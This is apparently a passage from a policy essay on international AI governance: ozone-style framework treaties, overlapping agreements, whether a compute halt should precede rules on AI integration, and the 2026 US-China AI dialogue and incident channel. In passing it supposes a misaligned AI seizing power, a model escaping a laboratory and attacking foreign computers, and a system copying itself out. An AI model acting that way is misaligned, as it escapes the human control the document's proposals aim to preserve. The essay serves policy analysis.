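A framework treaty is a compromise between the two. Governments first agree on definitions, reporting duties and regular meetings, then negotiate the actual limits in separate protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

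The ozone system's procedure for tightening limits would suit a compute cap particularly well. If the parties cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change then binds everyone without each country having to ratify it. A cap on training compute has to fall almost every year to keep up with better algorithms, so a similar procedure would save much negotiation. However, the United States and China would probably insist on a veto, which would remove most of the advantage.

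An AI framework could have one protocol on training and others on armed forces, decisions by officials, and taxes. Some of the machinery could serve several of them:

| Shared machinery | Use in a compute agreement | Use in an integration agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Register of advanced chips | Finding undeclared training sites | Finding companies that avoid a token tax by running their own models |
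| Data-centre records | Telling training from inference | Spotting a ministry whose use of AI has suddenly jumped |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reports of secret training runs | Reports of officials who approve everything unread |
| Power to withhold chips | Penalty for breaking the cap | Penalty for ignoring human control requirements |

The main weakness of frameworks is that a country can join one without accepting its more demanding protocols. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which would have limited its emissions. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, also a framework, partly avoids this problem by requiring each new party to accept at least two of its protocols. An AI convention could require every party to accept one protocol on compute and one on integration.

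That requirement would keep some countries out. Cihon and colleagues describe a general dilemma between breadth and depth, in which stricter obligations mean fewer members. Negotiators considerably weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

The compute and integration parts of an AI framework would also progress at different speeds. Only a few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Advanced chips likewise come from a few companies, but a frontier training run has no harmless substitute. Integration looks more like climate change, because nearly every employer and public agency contributes to it. The Kyoto Protocol took about three years to negotiate and eight more to come into force.

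Rules made for one purpose can also work against the other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. A compute agreement could similarly help new members automate faster if it rewarded them with access to chips and models, as the MIRI draft does. Negotiators who met under one framework would be more likely to notice this early, and could offer rewards that don't speed up automation, such as money or help with medical research.

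### Separate agreements and the gaps between them

Governments have already started to build a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping agreements and institutions on one subject, with none in overall charge. This complex includes the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the ILO's treaty on platform work. It may also come to include the global minimum tax, if governments use that to tax AI companies.

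This approach lets countries make progress where they can. Suppose that five agreements each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

If a single treaty contained all five parts and disagreement over any of them could sink it, the chance would be

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2 per cent.

Real negotiations affect one another, and governments can sometimes save a large package by trading a concession in one part for a gain in another. Still, the difference helps explain why governments rarely put everything into one treaty.

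A compute agreement may achieve little if one capable country stays out, whereas rules that keep judges or tax officials human protect people in any country that adopts them. Separate agreements therefore suit integration better. A compute limit has a greater need for a central body, though possibly one with few members.

The main drawback of this approach is that it leaves gaps. If a police force used autonomous drones against a demonstration, the weapons convention wouldn't apply because there is no war, and the government might claim the national security exception in the Council of Europe's convention. Both sets of negotiators acted reasonably, but the use of AI that may threaten people's influence most could fall outside both agreements.

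Powerful countries can also take an issue to whichever institution suits them. Cihon and colleagues give the example of intellectual property, which developed countries moved from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite protests from developing countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind. Countries that host AI companies could do the same with taxes on AI by insisting on whichever forum gives them the most influence.

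WTO rules could also cause difficulty, because a basic one requires each country to treat all members' goods equally. If a group of countries restricted imports from heavily automated competitors to keep people in work, those competitors could complain that this broke the rule. Cihon and colleagues report that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of such conflicts. An integration agreement without trade measures would leave its members' exporters and domestic firms much more exposed to automated competition.

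Separate agreements sometimes merge. Many trade deals eventually came under the WTO, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the various AI bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps, before deciding to centralise. That was reasonable advice in 2020, but AI capabilities now change too fast for governments to watch for decades before deciding.

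### Whether a halt should come first

Governments might try to halt the development of more powerful AI first, then use the time to negotiate rules on how AI is used. The argument for this order is that a catastrophe could happen soon, whereas people lose influence more slowly. A halt would also keep the gap from widening, during the talks, between what AI could do and what an integration agreement allowed.

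A pause on compute might not last long enough to negotiate an agreement on integration. Kyoto took eleven years from the start of negotiations to its entry into force, and the round of trade talks that created the WTO took more than seven. If developers kept tripling the efficiency of their algorithms every year, in a little over four years they could stay under the MIRI draft's cap and still match models trained with today's algorithms on a hundred times as much compute. The draft restricts research to prevent this, so the length of the pause depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to check. Small groups can reach agreement faster. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, 19 countries needed only eight months to agree on tariff cuts averaging 26 per cent.

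A halt could also weaken the demand for further rules. Much of the pressure on Trump and Xi to discuss AI in 2026 came from fear of a catastrophe, which a successful halt would relieve. Pressure over jobs would probably continue, because employers would keep using existing models to do work and people would notice. Few voters would notice that ministers had stopped relying on their officials' advice, so governments might negotiate about employment and leave out the state functions that matter more for people's influence.

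To avoid this, governments could make the end of the halt depend on the integration rules. Scher and colleagues have suggested that leaders could refuse to lift the restrictions until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. AI companies and the leading states would then have a reason to want the rules finished. Since the MIRI draft's council works by consensus, either the United States or China could block an end to the halt until they were. The condition would have no effect if neither government cared about it, and both might be happy to resume development without the rules.

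The order matters less for rules that help with both threats. Human control over weapons and major military decisions gives a misaligned AI fewer opportunities to seize power and preserves a government's need for people. Countries can agree on such rules without halting anything first.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a forum for either agreement is a new dialogue between the United States and China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump and Xi had agreed during Trump's visit to China to hold government talks. When Xi visited Washington that September, they formally established the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI"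 and the Chinese one uses "AI". Each commits its government to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Neither government has described any form of verification. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers abroad, the laboratory's government could decide that the incident was not serious enough to report, and the other side would have no agreed way to find out.

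The dialogue covers little of what a compute agreement would need. Before Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States left chip export controls out of its proposal for the alert system. It was also tightening those controls at the time. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes a move, days before the November summit, to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The announcements do not mention jobs, taxes or the use of AI by officials.

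The dialogue may not last either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that American and Chinese officials held a similar meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but that the arrangement did not survive the change of American administration. No treaty protects the new dialogue, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

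Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposes AI regulation, but reports differ on what kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would rule out almost any strict limit, including an American law. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. If Anadolu's wording is right, he was rejecting worldwide rules and might still accept a strict deal with China. Both report that he also opposed attempts to control or stifle the technology, so the United States is very unlikely to join a central compute body or a binding framework while he is president.

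Trump has accepted some agreements, but so far they are promises between two leaders, with no new institution and nobody to check them. The same visit produced the understanding, reported by Reuters, that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi speaks more warmly of shared rules, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

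The Cold War comparison is modestly encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and agreed on the first limits on their missiles nine years later. The incident channel could develop in a similar way if the two governments used it to agree on what counts as a serious incident. An AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory would be an obvious case, and a later compute agreement could use the definition. The governments could also include cases in which a military system acted without the human approval that both leaders say they want, which would give an integration agreement its first shared records.
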